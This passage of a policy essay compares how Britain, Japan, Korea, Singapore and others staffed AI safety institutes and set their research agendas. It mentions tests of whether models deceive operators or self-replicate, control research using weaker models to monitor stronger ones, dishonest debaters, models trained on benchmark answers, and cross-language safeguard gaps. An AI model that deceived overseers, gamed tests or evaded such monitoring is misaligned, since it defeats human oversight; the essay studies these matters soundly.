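HELM weakens the usual first objection to relying on universities, which is that they lack access to models. Three of the 30 models it tested were closed to the public, including one from Anthropic, so at least some developers would let academics test such a model in 2022. HELM did not test Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher. It also studied every model only through the text that went in and the text that came out, because researchers could rarely get more access than that. A prime minister has a better chance of getting the deeper access that AISI wants than a professor, who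 depends on developers' goodwill.

Even public access caused problems. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name or telling users, and that a change by OpenAI broke several of their agents. These problems would be easier to avoid if the developer agreed to the test and assigned engineers to help.

Computing power was a smaller obstacle, at least for testing. The Princeton-led project used 2.5 billion tokens, enough for only 25 full-length attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated network attack on which AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt. At the price Kapoor and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.1, ten attempts would cost at least $15,000 without discounts. A university group could afford that once, but not for every new model and every simulated attack. A government grant could have covered the difference. Training large models to bring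 out hidden abilities takes more specialised equipment, but the supercomputer that AISI helped to create is at the University of Bristol.

The pressure to publish is harder to fix with money. Liang and colleagues released every prompt and answer, which lets others check the work but also makes the tests easier to game. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers built "cheating" models by training them on the test questions from a smaller version of HELM. Publishing a test about pathogens could also help the people it is meant to guard against. But if the questions are kept secret, a doctoral student who spent a year on them might have nothing to put in a thesis.

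Academic careers also tend to reward creating new benchmarks more than maintaining old ones. Kapoor and colleagues complain that leaderboards often lack the latest models. They planned to maintain their own for two years, so some academics are willing to do this work. But an institute has to test whatever models arrive, even if it learns nothing new from them.

Teaching is also a practical obstacle. A developer may offer a model for a week or two, and that period may clash with term or exams. Few professors can cancel everything else at short notice, and their students have their own deadlines.

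A university could have brought in virologists from other departments, but most machine learning groups had few ties to the officials who hold secret information about attackers.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, when it set up the taskforce. Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, created the institute in 2015 to work on data science. It added AI two years later, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. The government gave the job of testing frontier models to someone else, though the institute might have looked like a natural choice.

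*How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay drawing on interviews with current and former insiders, blames the partnership with universities. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs and often gave the institute no more than a couple of days a week. One former employee said some of them treated it as "a fancy coffee room". The founding universities paid into the institute and received grants from it. In 2019 they put in £5 million and got back £9.8 million, so each had a reason to put its own research first.

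The essay's most relevant criticism is that the institute missed language models, which its output reportedly did not mention until early 2023. That March, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) published a new strategy with ambitions in areas from climate change to financial stability. According to the essay, the 66-page document refers to large language models once. Ian Hogarth had covered them in an annual report on AI in 2019, four years before he became chair of the taskforce. A former government insider also complained that the institute took 18 months to produce a pandemic analysis that a competent team could have finished in one month.

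Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and the essay is openly hostile to the institute's work on ethics. But the institute's senior researchers did not deny that they had been late to language models. They replied that the technology had surprised the whole world and that singling them out was unfair. Its chief executive at the time, Adrian Smith, pointed to briefings, training and roundtables for officials, which are useful but very different from testing a model.

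The institute's defenders have better evidence in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). An independent panel carried out the review between May and December 2023, while the taskforce was assembling its team. The panel saw "strong evidence" of high-quality research, recommended further funding and specifically praised the Research Engineering Group. A standing group of research engineers is close to what a testing team needs, and critics who describe the institute as a group of part-time professors leave it out.

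The same panel supported much of the criticism of how the institute was run. It concluded that governance was a barrier to the institute's national role and that nobody had defined how the institute should work for government. The balance between employees and people on secondment was also unsettled. An institute with these problems could have contributed engineers to a testing programme in 2023, but it was poorly placed to run one at short notice.

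Its reputation was also low in Westminster. In June 2023, the month the taskforce began, Tony Blair and William Hague called for a new national laboratory to replace it, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023).

Ministers could not simply have ordered the institute to change course. Alex Chalmers, a critic writing for UnHerd (2025), points out that they do not choose its chief executive or chair and have no say in its strategy. Later events show how slow persuasion could be:

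- In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security.
- In August it agreed to do more defence work, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports. Chalmers wrote that its leaders were meanwhile telling staff the focus would not change.
- By mid-September the chief executive had resigned, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). The minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the institute still had to move away from its broad portfolio (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).
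- In April 2026 reviewers still found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence.
- In November 2026 a review saw "positive progress" on value for money, as Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports.

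That took 16 months, twice as long as the taskforce needed to go from one researcher to testing unreleased models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kyle wanted the institute to give up existing projects, and an offer of new money for a new task in 2023 would have met less resistance. Money mattered, because the institute's 2024 settlement was £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*, or £20 million a year, which is less than a third of AISI's current budget.

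One part of the institute, its defence and security programme, resembled a government testing body. It had its own team and research agenda, and close ties to the intelligence agencies. Even the hostile essay praises it. The government could have built a testing unit like it, with full-time staff and a separate reporting line to ministers. That would have provided some engineers and a payroll, but the government would still have had to recruit people who knew how to elicit a model's abilities.

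### Part-time directors, grants or a university host

The taskforce did use academics, starting with a part-time appointment, which was the quickest method. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. A part-time professor can choose the research questions, judge candidates and attract good students within weeks. This works if other people are there every day to build and run the tests. Critics of the Alan Turing Institute complain that too many of its researchers were part-time at once.

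Grants can involve many more groups, but academics usually choose what to study with the money. In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, put £31 million into Responsible AI, a programme led by the University of Southampton. *How not to build an AI Institute* lists a study of music that keeps tired drivers awake among the programme's projects. The study may be good research, but ministers could not have learned from it whether a model could break into a network. A contract for a particular test would have been more useful because the government would have set the problem, as IARPA did for its TrojAI contests.

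Secondments solve more of the problems. A researcher who joins a government team full time for a year or two can sign its secrecy rules, use its access to unreleased models and work free of the university timetable. The university has to find someone to cover the teaching, and the researcher may publish less. For a government that wanted HELM's builders in 2023, a secondment was probably the best offer, though some would have preferred to stay at Stanford or go to a company for far more money.

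A university could also have hosted the whole institute, as some governments abroad later arranged. A host can hire foreigners, set its own pay within limits and protect researchers' freedom to publish. But developers would have wanted secure rooms and lists of named staff, and ministers would have wanted quick answers. The Turing's history suggests that a partnership of several universities would have been an especially poor host, because each partner expects a share of the money and a vote.

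If a government had commissioned a group like HELM's in mid-2023, it could plausibly have had automated tests of public models' knowledge of dangerous subjects within six months. Stanford already had the software, so most of the work would have been finding specialists to write and mark the questions. Useful cyber tests with agents might have taken until mid-2024, judging by when Cybench appeared. Both estimates are for public models only. To test unreleased ones, the academics would have needed a small government team, rather like the early taskforce, to negotiate access and keep the secrets.

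### Professors who count twice

Turning to universities would still have involved people from the safety community. David Krueger, for example, belonged to both groups. Academic benchmarks also come partly from the safety community. Two of the ten scenarios in the smaller version of HELM come from papers led by Dan Hendrycks, who now runs the Center for AI Safety. Kapoor and colleagues used a shortened version of SWE-bench made by Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research.

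Researchers could use these benchmarks without belonging to the safety community, and anyone could have downloaded them. The overlap between university groups and the safety community matters more for the counterfactual. If "without the safety community" means without staff from alignment non-profits, almost all university researchers would still have been available in 2023. If it also excludes academic alignment groups, governments would have lost many of the professors who had thought about loss of control, but kept most of those who knew how to design a fair test.

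## What did governments build when they recruited elsewhere?

Other countries provide real cases, whereas any estimate of what NIST, the security agencies or universities could have done is a guess. Eight of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes are neither British nor American. Several of these governments put the work inside an existing public body, which then supplied or hired the staff. There is no sign that any of them drew heavily on alignment organisations, although their staff's careers are even harder to trace than those of staff in Britain.

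### Existing hosts and small teams

According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an October 2024 study by the think tank CSIS, Japan placed its new body in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a state agency. Singapore chose a centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea chose the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The Japanese institute's own page also places its secretariat in IPA (J-AISI, 2026), and ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute among its divisions. France relied on a group of existing bodies. Its national metrology laboratory, LNE, and the computer science institute Inria started a joint evaluation programme in May 2024.

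CSIS estimated that most members had budgets of around $10 million a year and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. The table's set-up figures for Singapore and the EU come from Araujo and colleagues. A dash marks missing evidence. The entries for Singapore, Canada, France and Australia mostly describe 2024, so some will be out of date.

| Place | Founded | Host | Main source of staff | Staff | Budget | First published model test | Tests unreleased models? |
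|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA | IPA, the research institute RIKEN, industry | about 30 (March 2026) | ¥380 million extra (fiscal 2024), ¥8.8 billion extra (fiscal 2025) | joint tests, reported February 2025 | no (April 2026) |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre funded in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | — | — | $37 million to set up the centre | joint tests, reported February 2025 | — |
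| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI | recruits through ETRI | 6 technical evaluators (September 2026) | — | — | — |
| Canada | announced April 2024 | — | — | — | C$50 million, period not stated | — | — |
| France | programme announced May 2024 | LNE and Inria | — | — | — | — | — |
| EU | early 2024 | European Commission | — | about 60 (March 2026) | €46.5 million to set up | — | — (has legal rights of access) |
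| Australia | undecided in October 2024 | — | — | — | — | — | — |

The bodies with gaps in the last two columns may have tested models and kept the results secret, as the British and American institutes do with some of theirs. But an institute with a strong record of testing frontier models would have good reasons to mention it.

The EU's AI Office is unusual because it is a regulator. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can request information from developers, impose sanctions and rely on legal guarantees of access to models. Britain's AISI has none of these powers. The EU's testers therefore need less of the personal trust that a well-known alignment researcher might bring to negotiations with a developer. The office still needs staff who can elicit a model's abilities, and it is unclear from its headcount of 60 how many can do this.

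Canada's institute has at least put money into safety research through the Alignment Project, a fund of roughly £15 million that it and AISI announced in July 2025. The fund supports research on keeping AI systems under human control. A government could therefore fund the safety community's work even if it hired no one from that community.

Korea AISI has few technical evaluators despite having a technically strong host. Its host, ETRI, has its own AI laboratories, and Korea AISI's *AISI Career* directs applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), a report in the Korean newspaper 이데일리, counts six people doing technical evaluations at Korea AISI, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The report overstates the gap with Britain, because 200 is roughly the entire staff of Britain's AISI. A Japanese government count from 2025 puts the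 British institute's specialists at 90, which would still be 15 times as many as Korea's.

The Korean government also gave its institute a different job. According to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, the institute both evaluates risks and helps Korean companies compete and expand abroad. At the launch, the director, Kim Myung-joo, announced that safety evaluations would cover deepfakes because the government had already budgeted for measures against them (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*). Two years later, in an interview with ZDNet Korea, he called for a safety system whose benefits the public could feel (김, 2026). In October 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) still described the institute as building a national evaluation system.

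Unlike its American counterpart, the institute has a basis in law, the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). However, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the science ministry plans to spend more than ₩6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than ₩30 billion on safety and trust. The government has put so little money into testing that it would be hard to blame the small number of Korean tests on a failure to recruit alignment researchers.

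### Singapore and the joint tests

Singapore is the best example of published testing outside Britain and the United States. Its government repurposed the Digital Trust Centre, which already had a university host and funding. CSIS ranked the resulting institute among the network's more mature members, alongside the British and American institutes. It also credited Singapore with Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models released around the same time as AISI's Inspect.

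Members of the network ran the tests jointly. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes their timeline. In February 2025, members reported on the second exercise, which concerned how to evaluate models across the world's languages. A detailed account followed in June, and the results of a third exercise were released in July, when the network met in Vancouver. Singapore's institute published the detailed reports on both exercises.

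Testing models in local languages is a sensible specialism for a small institute. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay or Japanese, and an automatic translation can hide how useful the answer is. Native speakers can judge that better than a team in London or Washington, and a government can find them without connections to the safety community. Singapore also runs a red-teaming challenge in which participants from several countries try to make models misbehave. Private Japanese security companies joined J-AISI in the January 2026 round.

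Singapore meets two of the five conditions for comparable testing capacity, since it has reusable tools and publishes results. It probably meets a third by having its own tests. There is no clear evidence that it tests unreleased models, or that a developer has changed a product because of its findings. The joint exercises were part of a network that includes the British and American institutes, so they are weak evidence of what Singapore could have done alone.

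### Japan's guides

Japan started almost as early as the United States. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of an AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024, the month the American institute got its first director. The Japanese institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, had worked at IBM Japan from 1999 and moved in 2021 to the insurer Sompo, where she still holds a senior data job. Some of her staff also have posts at IPA or RIKEN. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, along with five research organisations.

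The institute has mostly produced guidance. It published guides to evaluating AI systems, red-teaming, managing data quality and responding when an AI system fails. It also wrote a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. Its standards team helped run the Japanese side of an international committee on AI standards. In September 2025 it released an open-source tool that companies can use to test their own systems.

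In April 2026 the government judged this insufficient. 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper by Japan's Cabinet Office on strengthening the institute, states that J-AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for checking Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information. Nobody at J-AISI was testing for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office also criticised J-AISI for failing to direct the national research institutes, which had relevant expertise, and merely using what they produced.

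That is a harsh assessment of an institute 26 months after it opened, though the Cabinet Office was also making a case for more money. The assessment slightly understates the institute's abilities, since it had helped to lead the network's work on joint testing, but contributing to a joint exercise is easier than running a full evaluation alone.

The Cabinet Office blames a shortage of staff and money. J-AISI adds that restrictions on civil servants' pay make it hard to attract AI specialists, and that it cannot act quickly because it is a "virtual organization" spread across many bodies, each with its own information rules. The pay restrictions and the structure would have hampered alignment researchers as much as anybody else.

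But a shortage of people cannot be the whole explanation. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the US institute in October 2024, and the Cabinet Office puts the number for that year at about 30. A team of that size tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. J-AISI had about as many people, even if some were part-time. The Americans had at least four advantages: agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, experienced British partners, a head of AI safety who had already run a testing project, and orders to test models. The Japanese institute's listed duties were to study evaluation methods, consider standards and work with other countries.

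Japan has since decided it wants a testing body after all. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to take AISI as its benchmark, build a staff of 60 and allow salaries above civil service rates. On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

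Funding arrived faster than staff. The extra ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025 is about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, or two-thirds of AISI's annual budget. But much of it is for purposes other than frontier testing, including checks on Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents and research on robots that work alongside people. The item closest to frontier testing pays for studies to prepare for a dedicated test environment.

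The hiring plan also shows what a government gets when it turns to its own ministries. The Cabinet Office asked them to lend J-AISI 13 officials for one to two years:

- five to work on safety guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health care and finance
- three to work on AI security and national security
- three to handle administration
- one to work with foreign institutes
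- one to survey how people use AI

J-AISI was hiring researchers and engineers separately, but these officials would mostly have strengthened the work it already did.

Anthropic's Mythos then made the matter more urgent. A draft plan in June put J-AISI in charge of evaluating models' cyber abilities and proposed getting the newest models through developers and foreign governments, according to 아시아투데이's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*. The Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the cabinet approved a revised plan on 14 July. J-AISI had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but its main terms cover shared information, tools and discussions, and do not mention testing models before release.

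J-AISI's organisation chart showed six teams in March and three by July, one of them for evaluation and research. Its publications were still mainly guides. Japan now has money, political support and an order to test, and it is recruiting from ministries, laboratories and companies. If J-AISI publishes a convincing test of an unreleased model in the next year or two, that will be the strongest evidence so far that a government can build this capacity without many recruits from the safety community.

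### Britain and the United States compared

The British and American institutes both recruited from the safety community but have ended up with very different resources. By Transformer's figures, the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American one, or nearly nine times as much if the American institute's loan is left out.

Staff numbers are less certain. Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart, which fits J-AISI's figures of about 200 for AISI and 60 for the US body. With the Korean figure of 34 for the US body, the ratio would be almost six. The lower figure might cover only evaluators, or it might be old, since the Cabinet Office still used a 2024 figure of about 30 in its 2026 paper.

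The comparison of funding per employee depends on which headcount is used for the American institute. AISI's £66 million was worth about $89 million in the spring of 2026, or roughly $440,000 for each of its 200 employees. The American institute's $15 million comes to about $440,000 each for 34 people, which would mean Britain has a bigger team but spends no more per person. If the institute has 60 people, the figure falls to $250,000, leaving American testers with much less money each for computing, contractors and everything else. Neither calculation includes AISI's access to public supercomputers.

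AISI also has many more public results than the American institute. Developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with several findings and the American institute with none. AISI has also repeatedly retested the same models. When it tested a later version of Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

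Repeated tests let AISI track change over time, which an institute that tests only an occasional model cannot do. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded even that trend.

However, the American institute seems to have done a lot of testing. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one model may need several evaluations. The American institute's findings may have gone to officials instead of into developers' documents, and from June the White House stopped it from publishing most of its assessments. The number of published findings therefore depends on openness as well as skill.

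The two institutes also differ in influence. Transformer notes that AISI feeds its work into British regulation and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the US government should be able to do what AISI does, since the leading companies are American.

AISI's bigger team has not guaranteed it access to models, though. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

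The comparison is mainly a reason not to give recruits too much credit. If hiring from the safety community were enough to create a leading testing body, the American institute should have come closer to matching AISI, especially with Paul Christiano in charge of AI safety. But the comparison does not show that AISI could have succeeded without such people. The best test of that would be a country with AISI's funding and mandate but a different source of staff, and none existed before Japan's recent expansion.

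### Mandates, locations and borrowed tests

The most serious problem with comparing countries is that each government's choice of staff depended on the task. Britain wanted to test frontier models within months, so it looked for people who already worked on them. Korea wanted to support its companies as well as study risks, so a state research institute was a natural host. The safety community may therefore appear to have caused the testing when the decision to test led to the hiring.

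Japanese officials saw these differences as a choice between strategies. The Cabinet Office sorts countries into three groups: Britain and the United States, which built testing ability inside government; the EU and France, which it associates with law and market rules; and Singapore, Canada and Korea, which rely on open-source software and research communities. Japan hoped to combine the best of each. The grouping is crude, especially for France, which had no regulatory role of its own comparable to the AI Office's. But it does explain why a country that has published no frontier tests may not have tried to produce them.

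Britain's budget also makes the comparison difficult, because it was unusually large from the start. CSIS put it at about £50 million a year in 2024, when most other members had around $10 million. Some of the difference in output must come from this extra money. Money also attracts staff from outside the safety community. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that AISI had hired top researchers from large AI companies by 2024, and the Japanese Cabinet Office describes AISI's staff as professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI. Neither source mentions alignment non-profits.

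Most of the leading developers are American, which gives the US institute an advantage that its staff did not create. The US government can impose export controls on a model, as it did in June 2026, and it is a large customer. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, and AISI opened an office in San Francisco, but Singapore and Canada have fewer ways to make a developer cooperate. Even a highly skilled team in Seoul might have had to wait until a model was public to test it.

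Start dates matter too, because the British taskforce began 17 months before Korea's institute opened, a long head start in a new field. By then the British had tested unreleased models and published their methods. Later institutes also had less reason to copy the British. CSIS recommended that members of the network divide the work according to their strengths, since ten governments running the same tests would waste scarce staff. On that view, Singapore's work on languages is a contribution to a common effort, and a poor basis for judging whether Singapore could test a model's ability to attack a computer network.

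Finally, later institutes could build on AISI's work. Britain now coordinates the network, which shares evaluation methods and runs joint tests. Britain's early agreement with the United States provided for exchanges of staff and information, and a similar one with Canada also covered computing power. Anyone can download Inspect, AISI's testing software. If J-AISI does test an unreleased model, it may get the model through a foreign government and run the test in Inspect. Its success would then show that a country can catch up without many recruits from the safety community, but not how quickly Britain could have started without them in 2023.

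## Did the recruits' backgrounds decide which risks the institutes studied?

AISI studies several dangers that the AI safety community worried about before most governments did, above all the possibility that AI systems escape human control. The recruits may have brought those priorities with them. Ministers and security agencies could also have chosen the subjects and then hired people who knew about them, or AISI could have adopted the tests that developers already ran on their own models. AISI's published research plans help distinguish between these explanations because they show what it intended to study before and after particular researchers and ministers arrived.

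### The British agenda from 2023 to 2025

The government presented its first full plan to Parliament in November 2023. The plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four subjects for early tests. Tests of dual-use capabilities would cover help with cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, but also persuasion and large-scale disinformation. Tests of societal impacts would cover biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and trust in democracy. Staff would test system safety and security by trying to break models' safeguards. They would test for loss of control by checking whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to people's attempts to intervene.

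Three months later Hogarth published a list with similar headings but narrower contents. He limited misuse to chemical, biological and cyber risks. Under societal impacts he included how AI affects the people who talk to it and what they use it for, but he did not mention bias. The omission may mean little because his summary was short, but it came a year before ministers ruled out work on bias. In the report that contained the list, he also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who had been due to work on harms to society, would not be staying.

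The third plan is the research agenda that AISI published in 2025.

| Subject | DSIT, November 2023 | Hogarth, February 2024 | AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Other crime, such as fraud | not listed | not listed | yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | yes | in general terms | yes |
| Bias and discrimination | yes | not listed | not listed |
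| Strength of safeguards | yes | yes | yes |
| Autonomy and loss of control | yes | yes | yes |
| Research on alignment and control | general safety research only | general safety research only | yes |

Most of the agenda was therefore in place by November 2023 and has lasted. The main changes are that it no longer covers bias and now includes crime, alignment and control. Different people seem to have made these changes.

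### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, renamed the institute in February 2025 and explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other programmes, such as a competition for technical solutions to discrimination. He had set up a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

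Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, was right that AISI had stopped monitoring bias, but wrong that it had stopped monitoring other societal risks and no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI "running amok". In his letter of 24 February, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI's agenda for that year lists teams on autonomous systems, control and alignment, and a new strand on "societal resilience", which covers problems such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets and changes in the labour market.

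Ministers and the institute's chair played down the change. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle said AISI's work "won't change". Hogarth told reporters that its focus had been on security "from the start". That is hard to reconcile with the founding announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, in which the UK government promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called unlikely but extreme.

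This episode is the best evidence that ministers had the final say. Kyle removed one subject, added another and assigned it a partner department, and there is no public sign that the researchers could have stopped him. It is less clear why he kept loss of control as a subject. His letter cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio led that report, and AISI had supplied its secretariat from the start. The report drew on experts from about 30 countries, so AISI's staff did not dictate its conclusions, but Kyle was relying partly on evidence that his own institute had helped to assemble.

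### What ministers had decided before the researchers arrived

The government announced the original body, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding in April 2023, two months before Hogarth arrived and five months before he announced his first research director. According to Computer Weekly, its job was to carry out safety research and advise on the risks and opportunities of AI. So ministers had funded safety research before hiring almost anyone to do it. The exception is Nitarshan Rajkumar, who joined the department also in April 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce later said he had "materially influenced" the government's investments in frontier AI safety.

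The taskforce's remit narrowed over the next seven months. In September it added "Frontier" to its name because of the risks from the most advanced models, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament emphasised public safety and global security. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that two of the taskforce's original jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI, would stay in the department. The new institute would keep only safety research and evaluations.

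Hogarth and the first researchers were in post while this happened, and they may have encouraged it. But other people had influence too. Hogarth attributed the taskforce's mission to the prime minister, and three national security officials sat on its advisory board. In her foreword to the founding paper, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged that some of the risks were "contentious and polarising". She then quoted the mathematician I.J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." By including this in a paper to Parliament, Donelan at least accepted responsibility for the priority, whoever suggested it.

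An institute with no alignment researchers would probably still have started with chemical, biological and cyber misuse. GCHQ and the defence laboratories had worked on these threats for decades, and DSIT argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

Loss of control is different because the security agencies showed little interest in it, and the wording of the British founding paper suggests that the idea came from the safety community. DSIT planned to test for "autonomously replicating, and adapting to human attempts to intervene". Before the taskforce existed, the non-profit ARC Evals had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation". The resemblance could be a coincidence, but ARC Evals was one of the taskforce's first partners. If the idea came from ARC Evals, it reached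 the government through a partner organisation, so a rule against hiring alignment researchers would not have kept it out.

The safety community could also have influenced ministers directly. Politico argued this in 2023, in a story that Byline Times describes as being about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak's AI agenda. If Politico was right, Sunak adopted the community's priorities before he recruited from it. Ministers would then have set the agenda, as their defenders say, but under the safety community's influence, as their critics say.

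### The tests that developers already ran

AISI might also have studied these risks because developers did. According to DSIT, most evaluations of the most advanced models in 2023 took place inside the leading companies. At the Bletchley summit, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models. An institute that needs a developer's consent has good reason to start with tests the developer understands and accepts.

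This probably made it easier to agree on tests of cyber skills, biology and autonomy. It doesn't explain AISI's work on fraud and the labour market, which came from a minister and the institute's own planning. It also isn't fully separate from the recruits' influence, because company safety teams belong to the safety community on the broader definition, and Geoffrey Irving had led two such teams before he joined AISI. Some of the same people could have helped choose the subjects first at a company and then in government.

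### Alignment research and the choice of method

The recruits' backgrounds mattered most in alignment research. The founding paper set out plans for "foundational" safety research, but its examples included the effects of synthetic training data, responsible open-source development and ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personal assistants might create. None of these examples resembles the programme that AISI described in 2025, a year after Irving arrived.

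By then an alignment team was looking for ways to keep AI systems honest even if they became far more capable than people. It wanted "asymptotic guarantees". Researchers first prove that if a training process has converged (roughly, settled on a stable result), the system will have a desirable property, such as honesty. They then look for separate evidence that real training does converge. The proof is useless without that evidence, so the team planned experiments as well as theory.

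One of the methods it chose was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide who is right. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate in 2018, and Hogarth described him as best known for it. Debate has a serious problem with "obfuscated arguments", where a dishonest debater can quickly produce a flawed argument so complicated that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. AISI was optimistic about solving this. Another chief scientist might also have started an alignment team, but would have been very unlikely to build it around Irving's method.

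The control team studies how to restrict and monitor AI systems so that they cannot do serious damage even if their aims are bad. This resembles Redwood Research's demonstration at Bletchley, in which a weaker model checked a stronger one's code. Two alumni of the MATS fellowship, Alan Cooney and Joseph Bloom, have led closely related teams. But these links are weak evidence that the two men chose the subjects they worked on. Loss of control was on the agenda by November 2023, and an institute hiring someone to lead that work would naturally have looked for people with experience of it.

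Researchers from outside the safety community also brought their own interests. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, took charge of societal impacts in early 2024, and much of AISI's later work in that area consists of experiments on people. In one study, participants talk to a hidden player and have to guess the player's gender. The player may be a person or a chatbot, and may be lying. AISI has also surveyed more than a thousand people about how human a chatbot should seem. If Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, had run the same part of the institute, it might well have done more work on bias, at least until Kyle ruled that out.

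As far as the public record shows, a leader's background affected how the institute studied a risk more than whether it studied it. AISI's stated criteria for choosing risks are broad. It looks for severe and widespread harm or a threat to national security, for dangers that the most advanced models make worse, and for problems that suit a government body. Loss of control fits these criteria if one thinks it reasonably likely, and members of the safety community differ most from other scientists on how likely it is.

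### The Alignment Project

AISI also supports this research well beyond its own staff. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The fund offers researchers up to £1 million each and awarded its first grants to just over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 per project. The recipients are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that they can also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

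Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields the fund covers. Several of these are also in the alignment team's plan, so Irving's interests may have influenced what dozens of researchers outside government work on. Ministers still supported the fund, and David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the grants. A fund that other governments and companies help pay for could appeal to them even if they were not convinced by alignment theory.

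Now that Irving has left, the fund's later rounds will be a useful test of how much its priorities depend on individual researchers. If they keep the same emphasis on theory, the institute has adopted that emphasis. If they move towards whatever his successors know best, individual researchers have more influence than the official criteria suggest.

### The American agenda

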